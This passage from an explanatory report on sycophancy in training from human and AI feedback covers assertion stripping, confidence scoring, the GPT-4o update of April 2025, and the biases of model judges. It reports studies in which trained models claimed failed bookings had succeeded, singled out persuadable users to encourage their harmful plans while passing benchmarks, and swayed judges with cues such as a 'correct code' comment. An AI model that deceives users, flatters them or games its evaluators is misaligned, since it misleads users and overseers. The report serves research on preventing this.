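| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32.1% → 40.2% | 78.0% → 86.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.7% → 36.5% | 65.2% → 81.8% |

The comment made the judges more lenient with every program, right or wrong. A comment implying that an expert had written the code had much less effect. A comment such as "I'm new to coding" made GPT-4o reject more programs, both right and wrong. Judges remained vulnerable to such changes even when the researchers told them to write test cases before deciding. The judges tested all date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to sway.

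### A procedure for stripping an answer

Developers could remove assertions in four steps:

1. Find the assertions. Zhou and colleagues built a list of 76 expressions of certainty and 105 of doubt, and refined their search until it was over 90% accurate. A list like this finds "I'm certain" but misses "NASA's tables confirm it", so a language model would also have to look for sentences that vouch for the answer. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) offers a prompt that makes a model rate the assertiveness of a statement from 0 to 1.
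2. Delete the assertions, or normalize them by turning "It's definitely" and "I think it's" into "It's". A citation can stay if a program has confirmed that the source exists and the rater can open it.
3. Check that the content is the same. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) gives its annotators a suitable list for comparing two versions: the final answer, numbers, names, dates, whether the answer is yes or no, and any new facts. For a program, developers can run both versions.
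4. Show the evaluator the stripped answer, and use the score to train the policy model on the answer it originally wrote.

Here is how the two replies to the planet question might look before and after:

| Reply | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user | "You're quite right, it's definitely Mercury. It gets the most heat because it is closest to the Sun. I've checked this, and NASA's temperature tables confirm it." | "It's Mercury. It gets the most heat because it is closest to the Sun." |
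| Corrects the user | "I'm not completely sure, but I think it's Venus. Its thick atmosphere traps heat and keeps the surface at about 465 °C." | "It's Venus. Its thick atmosphere traps heat and keeps the surface at about 465 °C." |

The rater now compares two plain answers, each with a reason, and can no longer favor the wrong one for sounding confident or mark down the right one for admitting doubt. Stripping also removes "You're quite right", which would reveal the user's opinion to an evaluator who had seen only the neutral question. But a rater who believes that the closest planet must be the hottest can still choose Mercury, because stripping leaves the argument in place. Wen and colleagues found that training on approval can make wrong arguments more convincing.

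Some hedges are part of the content. If a model tells a patient that a pain "may be appendicitis", deleting "may" turns a possibility into a diagnosis. The checklist in step 3 would not catch this, because the names, numbers and final answer all stay the same. The instructions must therefore say to keep doubt about the subject and remove remarks about the model's own certainty, although a sentence such as "I think this is appendicitis" could be either.

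Training will also favor any assertion that the first step misses. If the detector deletes "I have checked this" but not "as the data make clear", answers with the second phrase keep their bonus and become more common. Developers would need to look for new phrases as training continues. Some cues are in the work itself, so stripping can't remove them. For example, when Moon's team replaced the variable names in wrong C++ programs with random strings of letters, GPT-4o accepted 47.2% of them, up from 41.6%.

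### What has and has not been tested

No one appears to have directly tested whether removing these claims before rating works as a remedy in training. Such a test would train one policy model on scores for complete answers and another on scores for answers with the claims removed, then compare how often each is right and how often each makes false claims. A smaller experiment would measure only whether human raters judge more accurately once the claims are removed, and no one seems to have run that either.

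Moon's experiment comes close to testing this remedy for model judges, since code without the comment is the same as code with the comment removed. By that comparison, removing it would reduce Claude 3.5 Sonnet's false-positive rate on C++ from 36.5% to 20.7%, but would also make it reject more correct programs. However, the researchers wrote the comment themselves, and a policy model in training could find subtler ways to vouch for its work.

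The nearest test in training is one of Leng's methods. On a quarter of the simpler prompts, the policy model had to state its confidence after its answer. A program removed that statement, the reward model scored the bare answer, and a formula then put the confidence back into the reward:

reward = answer's score + 2 × (answer's score − recent average score) × (confidence − 0.5)

Suppose recent answers have averaged a score of 1 and this one scores 2. The reward is 2.8 if the model stated 90% confidence and 1.2 if it stated 10%. If the answer scores 0, high confidence lowers the reward.

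The researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in several ways and tested it on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. In the table below, separation measures how well the model's stated confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Training | Calibration error | Separation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.21 | 0.59 | 71.8% |
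| Reinforcement learning, no confidence requested | 0.17 | 0.58 | 76.4% |
| Reward model sees the stated confidence | 0.22 | 0.51 | 77.5% |
| Confidence removed, then the formula | 0.05 | 0.58 | 77.0% |

When the reward model's input included the stated confidence, that confidence became almost useless for identifying right answers. Removing it from the input and applying the formula kept it useful and corrected most of the overconfidence. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removal, because no version removed the confidence without also applying the formula. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the same method lowered calibration error from 0.43 to 0.35 compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, but separation was 0.49. The model had become less confident overall without its confidence becoming better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

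The formula also compares confidence with the reward model's score, not with the truth. If the reward model favors agreement and scores the reply about Mercury above average, the policy model gets a higher reward for being more confident in it.

Other researchers leave the text alone and change the reward model. Leng's second method trains the reward model on pairs to favor high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. *One Bias After Another* removed a direction from reward models' internal activity, which worked better on hedging than on sycophancy. After the change for hedging, all five models penalized doubt less, and their average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%.

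Removing the directions for stated confidence had mixed results. Before removal, the correlation between the confidence level a reward model favored and the answer's correctness ranged from about 0 to 0.35. Full removal raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, whose preference had apparently contained useful information.

### Showing only the work

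A stricter version of the remedy deletes the argument along with the assertions, so the evaluator sees only the finished product, such as a translation, an essay or a program. This works when the evaluator can judge the product by inspecting it. A bilingual rater doesn't need the model's note about how faithful its translation is. But on the planet question, the rater would see only "Venus" and "Mercury" and would fall back on what they already believed. The policy model also gets no training in explaining itself, as happened with Wen's reading model when the reward depended only on its final choice.

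With code, developers can show raters the program and the log of its test run, and leave out the model's summary of what it did. The log has to come from the developers' own run, because a log that the model typed into its answer is just another claim. If the model also wrote the tests, raters need to see them, because passing weak tests is little evidence that the program is correct.

Code comments are harder to classify because they are part of the work, but the model can also use them to make claims. When Moon's team inserted comments that described the wrong task, GPT-4o accepted only 67.1% of the correct C++ programs, down from 89.5%. Developers could therefore hide the comments while an evaluator judges whether the program works, then score them separately for accuracy.

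### Claims that nobody scores

Once the evaluator no longer sees the model's claims of confidence and correctness, training does not directly make false ones more or less common. Suppose 30% of the policy model's answers falsely state that it has checked a source. If that claim adds 0.5 to an answer's score and β is 4, the ideal training formula raises the share to about 76%. If the claim is always removed before rating, two answers that differ only in that claim get the same score, so the share stays at 30%. The share could still rise if answers with the false claim are better in other ways.

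This hurts users, because they see the answers with the claims of confidence left in, and honest claims help them. In another of Zhou's experiments, participants played 50 rounds with an assistant that sounded sure when it was right and unsure when it was wrong. They learned to use its wording and made the right decision 97% of the time. Other participants had an assistant that was confidently wrong five times in the first 20 rounds. They made the right decision in 76% of those rounds, and in only 86% of the remaining 30, when the wording was accurate again.

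Scoring claims separately solves this problem. Some claims describe the model's actions, such as running a test or opening a web page, and a program can check them against a record of what the model did. In the example above, deducting 0.5 points for a false claim to have checked a source, instead of giving it zero, reduces the share of answers that contain one from 30% to about 5%.

### Scoring confidence against the truth

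A claim to be confident can't be simply true or false, so it needs a different kind of score. Developers can have the policy model state a probability that its answer is right, in a fixed place where a program can remove it before rating. Once the truth is known, the program compares the two. A common measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and lower scores are better. A model that states 90% confidence scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it is right and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, or 81 times as much, if it is wrong.

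The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets the best (lowest) average score by stating its real chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, stating 60% gives an average of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, while stating 90% gives 0.33 and stating 100% gives 0.40. This depends on squaring the gap between the stated chance and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Without squaring, stating 60% would average 0.48 and stating 100% would average 0.40, so the model would do best by claiming certainty.

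The Brier score can't replace a reward for the answer itself. A model that gives the wrong answer "Mercury" with 0% confidence gets a perfect Brier score of 0. Damani and colleagues avoided this by giving a point for a right answer and then subtracting the Brier score. Their experiment is the best evidence for scoring confidence this way.

A number is also easier to score than a phrase. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) found that a model's accuracy when it uses a given expression of confidence changes with the questions. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) likewise found that models attach different internal confidence to the same words on different sets of questions. A model's stated number doesn't automatically match its accuracy either, as the title of *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment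 More Than Correctness* (2026) suggests, which is a reason to train the number against outcomes.

This method requires a known outcome. For a request such as whether to leave a job, developers could use a rater's verdict as the outcome, but the model would then learn to predict approval, and its confidence would rise with its ability to persuade. They can instead train stated confidence on checkable questions and hope the training carries over to requests like this one. In Damani's experiment it partly carried over to new questions, but those had checkable answers too.

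## Separating the person who is persuaded from the person who rates

Developers can hide a user's opinion or an answer's claims from the rater only if the rater is not the user. A user who gives a thumbs-up to a reply already holds the opinion and has read the claims.

Developers want these ratings anyway, because users give them for free and know what they meant to ask. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) argues that a released model that kept learning from its own conversations would improve far more than one trained on a fixed collection of them. But in the 10,000 real chatbot exchanges that *WildReward* (2026) examined, about 82% of users' follow-ups expressed no view of the answer. Another 17% were negative, including some complaints about correct refusals.

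Users may also rate a model lower for holding to its position. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, randomly assigned people to one of four versions of the same model. One version had instructions to put accuracy first, two had instructions to be agreeable to different degrees, and the fourth had no special instructions. In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions with the model. In a second study, 198 people got feedback from it on emails they had written.

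In a separate test, a simulated user kept arguing for wrong answers. The accurate version was right 81.9% of the time, the uninstructed one 59.6% and the most agreeable one 8.7%. Participants nevertheless rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. The agreeable versions did not score significantly higher than the uninstructed one, so participants penalized resistance without rewarding extra flattery. They were discussing opinions or their own emails, so they had few chances to catch factual errors that would have given them a reason to value accuracy.

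In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely than the other participants to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

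On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were then using each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see there was a problem, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

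The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The account gives no weights and does not separate the effects of the changes, so we can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

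A fairly small weight on users' ratings could have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction 0.5 higher than agreement, users' ratings score agreement 1.5 higher, and the starting model agrees in 25% of attempts. At β = 4, the ideal training formula gives:

| Weight on users' ratings | Weight on the primary signal | Score advantage of agreement | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|---|
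| 0% | 100% | −0.5 | 4% |
| 10% | 90% | −0.3 | 9% |
| 25% | 75% | 0 | 25% |
| 40% | 60% | 0.3 | 53% |

OpenAI's tests before the launch generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users liked the new model. Some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though others were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

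The A/B test and the new reward signal both relied on users' judgments. If users reward a model for pleasing them, the model will also do well on a test of whether users like it. The expert testers were better placed to notice the problem because their job was to judge the model's behavior against the company's written standards.

### Training on hearts

Meta has published a more controlled test, along with the weights. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the heart that people can attach to a message from Meta's chatbot. People add one to only about 0.1% of messages, mostly in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and often as a way of saying goodbye.

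The researchers trained a reward model to predict which messages would get a heart. They combined it with rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (0.3), giving the heart model a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Real users then talked to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts. Hearts rose by 9.7% at a weight of 0.1 and by 28% at 0.3.

Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. The most visible change was a more positive and bubbly tone. Too much training against the heart model produced answers that ended with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" The heart model also gave lower scores to appropriate refusals, since people rarely reward a chatbot for refusing. Filtering the data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the safety reward to offset the problem. A heart on one message in a thousand also gives no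 information about the other 999, some of which may have been more useful.

### Training against users who can be swayed

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when users' ratings are the main source of reward. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. In each round, the researchers collected conversations, trained the model toward those rated well and away from those rated badly, and used the new model for the next round.

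Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-like conversations, the model learned to encourage drug use or violence when the user wanted to hear it. A booking assistant learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, and users couldn't see the failures. The model left out the risks when asked for advice on risky behavior, and it agreed with extreme views on political questions. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, also became more harmful.

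In those runs, all the simulated users gave good ratings to bad answers. The researchers then repeated the therapy experiment with only some users open to influence. When these were 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This also happened when the descriptions did not mention gullibility. The resulting model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

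The ideal training formula applies to each prompt separately, so a cue about who is writing is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose users who can be swayed score agreement 0.5 above a correction, and other users score it 0.5 below. If agreement starts at 25% and β = 4, training raises it to 71% with users who can be swayed and lowers it to 4% with the rest. If 2% of users can be swayed, average agreement falls from 25% to under 6%. A developer who checked only the average would think that training had nearly eliminated the problem.

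Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training examples, which did little to stop the harmful behavior in therapy conversations but improved the model's benchmark scores. They also used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which helped more in some settings. But in the booking task, the trained model stopped lying about bookings and started talking users out of making them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

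These experiments use only simulated users, which the researchers designed to reward bad answers. They show what training can do when such users exist, but not how many real users behave this way.

### Raters who were not in the conversation

A third-party rater has no stake in the user being right, and the model usually can't tailor its answers to that rater. Williams and colleagues point out that a model normally knows nothing about the paid raters who will score it, so it can learn only what works on them on average. The exception is a setup like that of Bai and colleagues, where the raters write the messages themselves and so reveal something about who they are.

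If the ratings in the example above came from people in the same population who had no part in the conversation, the average score would favor corrections by 0.48. Agreement would fall to about 5% with every user, including those who can be swayed.

Real data give some indirect support for using raters with less at stake. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared claims that mattered little to the user with claims that mattered a lot. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, the preference for the more validating response rose from 7.8 percentage points on low-stakes claims to 16.3 on high-stakes ones. In the data from Bai's team, where paid workers played the user, it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. The two datasets also differ in other ways, so this is only a hint that people want agreement most when the question is their own.

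A third-party rater can still be persuaded by the text, as Wen's raters were, and also knows less about what the user needed. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) found that outsiders who labelled the emotions in other people's posts agreed poorly with the writers' own labels (kappa between 0 and 0.45). *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024) found that people often misjudge what others would prefer. Such a rater may mistake needed comfort for flattery, or the reverse. Developers could reduce this problem by asking some users to write down what they want before they see an answer, and giving that note to the rater.

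Changing the rater also can't remove sycophancy that comes from earlier stages of training. The three model families that Yang and colleagues studied acquired most of their sycophancy in those stages.

### An evaluator the model cannot identify

In the Chinese civil-service experiment, graduates stopped favoring one supervisor when they didn't know which of the two would evaluate them. Developers can get the same protection by sending each conversation to a rater chosen at random from a large pool. This adds little when the raters weren't part of the conversation, because the model can't identify them from it anyway. It matters more when the same people both talk to the model and rate it. If they rate each other's conversations, the model can't use what a person reveals to tailor its answers to the rater.

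Drawing raters at random doesn't remove weaknesses that most raters share, and it can dilute expertise. Suppose one rater in ten is an astronomer, who scores the correction about Venus two points above the agreeable reply about Mercury, while the other nine find that reply slightly more convincing and score it 0.3 points higher. The average then favors agreement by 0.07 points, and at β = 4 the share of agreeing answers rises from 25% to about 31%. For questions like this, the developer would do better to choose the astronomer than to draw at random.

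### Rating after the consequences are known

Another approach keeps the user as the rater but delays the rating until the user knows how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call this hindsight feedback in *RLHS*. A customer may be delighted to hear that a television has 8K resolution, but will feel differently when it arrives and lacks that feature.

Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and letting people act on bad advice can harm them, so Liang and colleagues simulated the customers and outcomes during training. The chatbot could see the features of three products, but the simulated customer could not. The customer asked questions and decided whether to buy. A language model then simulated the result, such as whether the product met the customer's requirement, and the customer rated the chatbot after learning it. The simulated result doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims,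 so the chatbot gains nothing by making the purchase sound better than it is. Even when they used the chatbot's own underlying model as the simulator, this hindsight training left customers better off than ordinary training did.

The researchers then tested the trained models on 200 people. To measure how well each choice served the customer, they scored it 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement, and up to 1, depending on the price, for buying one that met it.

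| Result with human customers | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the choice to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome was known, customers could hardly tell the two models apart. A developer collecting ratings at that point would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

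The task suits the method unusually well. A program could check whether a television has 8K resolution, so a verifiable reward would probably have worked too. Hindsight would be more useful for a question such as whether to leave a job, but there the simulated outcome would be a guess. People who bought nothing learned nothing new before their second rating, so a chatbot that talked them out of a good purchase could keep its high score, much like the booking assistant that steered users away from booking.

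How long to wait matters as well. Liang and colleagues treat a customer's total benefit as a sum over time in which each step counts γ times as much as the one before. A rating given N steps after the conversation then misses at most this share of the largest possible difference between two answers:

share still unseen = γ^(N+1)

With γ = 0.9, that is 31% after 10 steps and 4% after 30. The result assumes the customer's preferences stay the same. If the model has changed what the person wants, as in Carroll and colleagues' example of Bob and the conspiracy content, a later rating may reward the influence. A short delay can also make the problem worse. In the advice setting of Williams and colleagues, simulated users who went ahead with the risky behavior enjoyed it at first, which could raise their later ratings, so the model learned to encourage the behavior.

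### How much weight developers give to users' ratings

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI did not promise to stop training on users' ratings. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would change its methods "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". A longer account a few days later still described the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal as often useful. In it, OpenAI also committed to testing for sycophancy before each release and to blocking a launch over behavior problems even when A/B tests look good. It planned an optional trial phase for users who want to give direct feedback, which would provide earlier warnings but again rely on the people the model is trained to please. OpenAI did not state in either account how much users' ratings count toward the reward.

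Han and colleagues at Meta concluded that a weight of 0.1 on hearts struck a healthy balance, and warned against using the heart model alone. In 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, also at Meta, put more emphasis on who does the rating. They suggest that more representative groups of raters may better capture people's preferences against inappropriate validation.

Long-term satisfaction is closer to hindsight than a thumbs-up is, but how much closer depends on how the developer measures it. Han's team chose hearts partly because they correlate with users returning. When the share of hearts in a user's first-day reactions was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. A developer who measured satisfaction by return visits could still reward flattery, since most people in the 500-person study wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic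 assistant. Yang and colleagues also observe that developers tend to benefit when sycophancy increases use, while users bear most of the risks.

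## Model judges in place of human raters

An outside rater who replaces the user is still a person whom the policy model's text can persuade. Many developers therefore use a model judge, which can score any number of answers without getting tired and works from the same written instructions every time. Developers can blind it by editing its input. They can also give it the same answer twice, once with a cue such as a citation and once without, and measure the change in score. A person would remember the first version, so the same test on people needs two groups of raters.

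Model judges are also cheap. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) estimated that labelling comparisons with a language model cost less than a tenth as much as paying people. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) recorded prices for five current judges. At those prices, the median cost of 1,000 comparisons was about $1.50.

### How easily text persuades people

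The best evidence that people are easy to sway comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text for about 14 minutes. Some talked to an AI system, and others to an ordinary member of the public, a professional canvasser or one of 56 elite competitive debaters. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and earned bonuses for doing well. The AI systems still moved participants 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than the canvassers. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI system raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a canvasser.

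The AI systems' advantage over the debaters seems to come from volume. They wrote about 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Across the groups, the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants hardly noticed false claims, as the share of a partner's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with their sense that the partner had lied or made things up.

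Rating differs from the task in the study, since a rater usually reads one finished answer and looks for faults. But a rater with a few minutes to check a long answer full of specific claims faces the same difficulty. The effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but that doesn't help a developer whose raters score an answer as soon as they have read it. The study also didn't test models as listeners, so it is evidence against human raters but not for model judges.

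### From a verdict to a reward

Lee and colleagues, at Google, tested two ways of training on a model's judgements. In the first, which developers call reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the model judge takes over the raters' comparisons and the rest of the procedure stays the same:

1. The judge reads a prompt, two answers and some instructions, and writes out its reasoning about which answer is better.
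2. The researchers read off the probability that the judge's next word will be "1" or "2".
3. They repeat this with the answers in the opposite order and average the two results.
4. They train a reward model on the averages and use it for reinforcement learning.

Suppose the judge gives the correction about Venus a 70% chance of being the better answer when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. The label is the average, 60%, and a reward model that fits it exactly will score the correction ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, above the reply that agrees about Mercury.

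The other method uses no reward model. The judge rates each answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, and the reward is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. If the judge gives a 20% probability to a rating of 6, 50% to 7 and 30% to 8, the average is 7.1, which is about 0.36 on the researchers' scale from −1 to 1. This avoids a weakness of reward models, which learn from the starting model's answers and become less reliable as training changes those answers.

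People then compared answers from the trained models:

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful conversation |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback preferred to imitation only | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback preferred to imitation only | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback preferred to human feedback | 50% | 52% |
| Direct rating by a smaller judge preferred to imitation only | 74% | 66% |

On a third task, avoiding harmful answers, people rated 88% of answers harmless when the model was trained on AI feedback, 76% when it was trained on human feedback and 64% when it was trained by imitation only. A needless refusal counts as harmless, so these scores don't show which model was more useful. Combining both kinds of feedback did no better than human feedback alone.

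The table shows that people liked text from models trained on AI feedback about as much as text from models trained on human feedback. It can't show whether AI feedback made the policy model less persuasive when wrong, because the final judges were people reading the text. Wen's experiments show that human approval and correctness can differ widely.

No one seems to have repeated this comparison with models from 2025 or 2026. The April 2026 survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* still relies on Lee's study for the claim that AI feedback can match human feedback. The closest later test is Mu's comparison of rule-based rewards with human safety ratings.

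### Are models harder to sway?

Lukassen and colleagues ran the most recent broad test of model judges. They used questions and cues from CALM, a benchmark that *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) introduced. Each item has two answers, one known to be better. The researchers add a cue that should make no difference, such as a false citation, and see whether the judge changes its verdict. Because a judge may also change its verdict for no reason, they subtract the changes that occur when they send the same prompt again:

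excess = share of verdicts that change with the cue − share that change on plain repetition

Simply repeating the same judgment changed between 2% and 9% of the five 2026 judges' verdicts on everyday requests, so even a judge with fixed instructions is not perfectly consistent.

Every judge had instructions to ignore the order and length of the answers and the names of the assistants. The judges from 2026 largely ignored order and names. Swapping the answers produced an excess of 37 and 21 points in two judges from 2024, but of at most 6 in the judges from 2026. A sentence claiming that most people preferred one answer also had little effect on the newer judges, as did a label naming a famous model as its author.

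Early model judges tended to favor long answers, and Lukassen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Saito and colleagues in which models did this more than people did. All five judges from 2026 had the opposite bias and favored the better answer less when the researchers padded it. This may be partly justified, since padding can make an answer worse.

Emotional wording had a large effect on both old and new judges. The researchers used versions of each answer rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. The next table gives each judge's accuracy before and after the cues were added, averaged over the tests. The first column covers mathematics and science questions where both answers were correct and one was clearer, with padding and emotional wording as the cues. The second covers everyday requests with the other cues.

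| Judge | Mathematics and science | Everyday requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% → 81% | 56% → 53% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 99% → 87% | 65% → 64% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% → 77% | 76% → 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% → 84% | 80% → 74% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96% → 84% | 80% → 74% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% → 81% | 72% → 67% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% → 83% | 72% → 69% |

Over two years, the judges got better at everyday comparisons but no steadier when the presentation changed. The emotional rewrites may also have made some answers less clear, and the researchers had no human judgements of the same items to check this.

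*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes model judges that favor cited sources, numbers and technical terms, whether or not they are correct. In Lukassen's test, however, adding an invented citation to the better answer made the 2026 judges less likely to choose it. The effect was clearest in typed decision models, a newer and cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each allowed verdict and writes no text. A typical decision model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the false citation was on the worse answer and fell to 41% when it was on the better one. Penalizing an invented source is reasonable, but a judge that penalizes all citations would mark down a correct answer about Venus for linking to the right NASA table. Nobody has yet run the test with real citations.

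The same researchers did not test confident wording or the user's own opinion. The best evidence on wording is still Moon's experiment with the comment "correct code". For opinions, they cite work by Hu and colleagues on a decision model called Jev. Adding an observer's opinion to the input changed 12.1% of Jev's decisions, while adding two unrelated sentences changed 4.6%. A user's wrong suggestion changed some reward models' choices far more often.

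Some model judges favor their own writing, a bias human raters can't have. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) looked for this bias but had too little data for a firm conclusion. *Play Favorites* (2025) compared models' scores with human ones and found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own answers, and that GPT and Claude models favored answers from their own families. A small Llama model was harsher on its own answers. Model judges also gave longer answers higher scores, but controlling for length barely changed the self-preference results. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) notes that few researchers had tried to reduce the bias, and tries to do so by changing the style of the responses and the data used in later training.

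*Justice or Prejudice?* advises against letting a model judge its own answers. Lee's direct method did this on the conversation task, using the untrained policy model as the judge, and people still preferred the result 66% of the time. A judge that favors its own answers can evidently still provide useful feedback, though the trained model may also pick up the judge's style.

Few studies give people and models the same test. Lukassen and colleagues cite one from 2024, by Chen and colleagues, in which false references and rich formatting swayed both. This evidence does not show that models are harder to sway in general. Current judges resist some cues that fooled older ones but are still swayed by others, and developers can at least find out which cues sway a judge at little expense.

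### What a judge inherits from raters

A language model used as a judge has usually been trained on feedback itself. If the raters favored agreement, the judge may too, and the policy model then learns the raters' habit through the judge. Gaebler's team found sycophancy in one model's rankings, which fits this pattern.

Nobody seems to have traced a particular bias in a judge back to particular raters. A model could also learn to favor length, detail and citations without any raters, because these often accompany good work in its original training text. Later changes to the model can add new biases. When told that most people preferred the worse answer, the language model Qwen3.8-27B changed 6 more verdicts in 100 than chance would explain, and two decision models that other companies built from it changed 26 and 27.

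The April 2026 survey treats the judge as a stand-in for the probability that a human prefers one response to another, and examines how well the two match. It mentions new methods that estimate people's preferences by combining many AI labels with a small number of good human ones. These methods correct the judge where it differs from the raters, but they would not correct a mistake that both make.

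### When every answer meets the same judge

Averaging scores across raters dilutes their individual quirks. Suppose ten raters each add 1 point to any answer containing a certain cue, and the cue is different for each rater. Averaged over the group, each cue adds 0.1 points. If 5% of the starting model's answers contain a given cue, training at β = 4 raises that share to about 7%. With a single model judge that has one such bias, the cue adds the full point, and the same training raises its share from 5% to about 74%.

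Human feedback has this problem too, since one reward model scores every answer in the run. But that reward model learns from many people, so it picks up their average bias, plus errors of its own. A reward model trained on one judge's labels picks up all of that judge's bias. Errors that most raters share, such as a preference for answers that agree with them, don't cancel out under either method.

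The bias can affect training without changing any verdicts. Among the decision models, cues such as a citation or a claimed majority moved the probability by more than 0.10 on 19–24% of prompts without changing the verdict. If a judge's probability for an answer drops from 70% to 60%, the judge still picks that answer, but the corresponding score gap falls by 0.44. At β = 4, that divides the odds of the answer by almost six. More generally, outputs optimized against a model judge can earn higher scores without being any better.

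### Several judges

One remedy is to average the scores of several judges. In the example above, adding two judges without the weakness cuts the bonus to a third of a point, and the share of answers with the cue reaches about 17% instead of 74%. Taking the lowest of the three scores would remove the bonus, but it would also let any one judge lower the final score, so a single judge that unreasonably penalizes citations could eliminate them from the policy model's answers.

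Panels of judges help only to the extent that their members make different mistakes. If three judges each get 20% of comparisons wrong, independently, their majority is wrong about 10% of the time. If they all get the same comparisons wrong, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, the same as a single judge.

Real judges are closer to the second case than a developer would like. Lukassen's team estimated how likely each prompt was to change a judge's verdict, and the estimates for decision models and 2026 language models had a correlation of 0.95. These judges came from several companies, although five of the eight decision models derive from the Qwen family. The prompt explained only about 40% of the variation in changed verdicts, so many errors were not shared. But for emotional rewrites, the prompt explained 90% of the variation among the language models, and a rewrite that fooled one judge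 tended to fool nearly all of them. The researchers also cite a study of rubric grading in which language models repeated about 96% of Jev's most confident wrong answers.

A panel should therefore include evaluators of different kinds, such as a model judge, a program that checks what it can, and a person.

### Human audits

In an audit, people carefully check a sample of the answers the judge has scored. The sample has to come from the current policy model, because training changes the kind of mistakes that reach the judge. Suppose the judge accepted 20% of wrong answers at the start, and a quarter of all answers are wrong. Checking 800 answers at random would turn up about 200 wrong ones, enough to estimate the false-positive rate to within 5 or 6 percentage points and probably to detect a rise to 30%.

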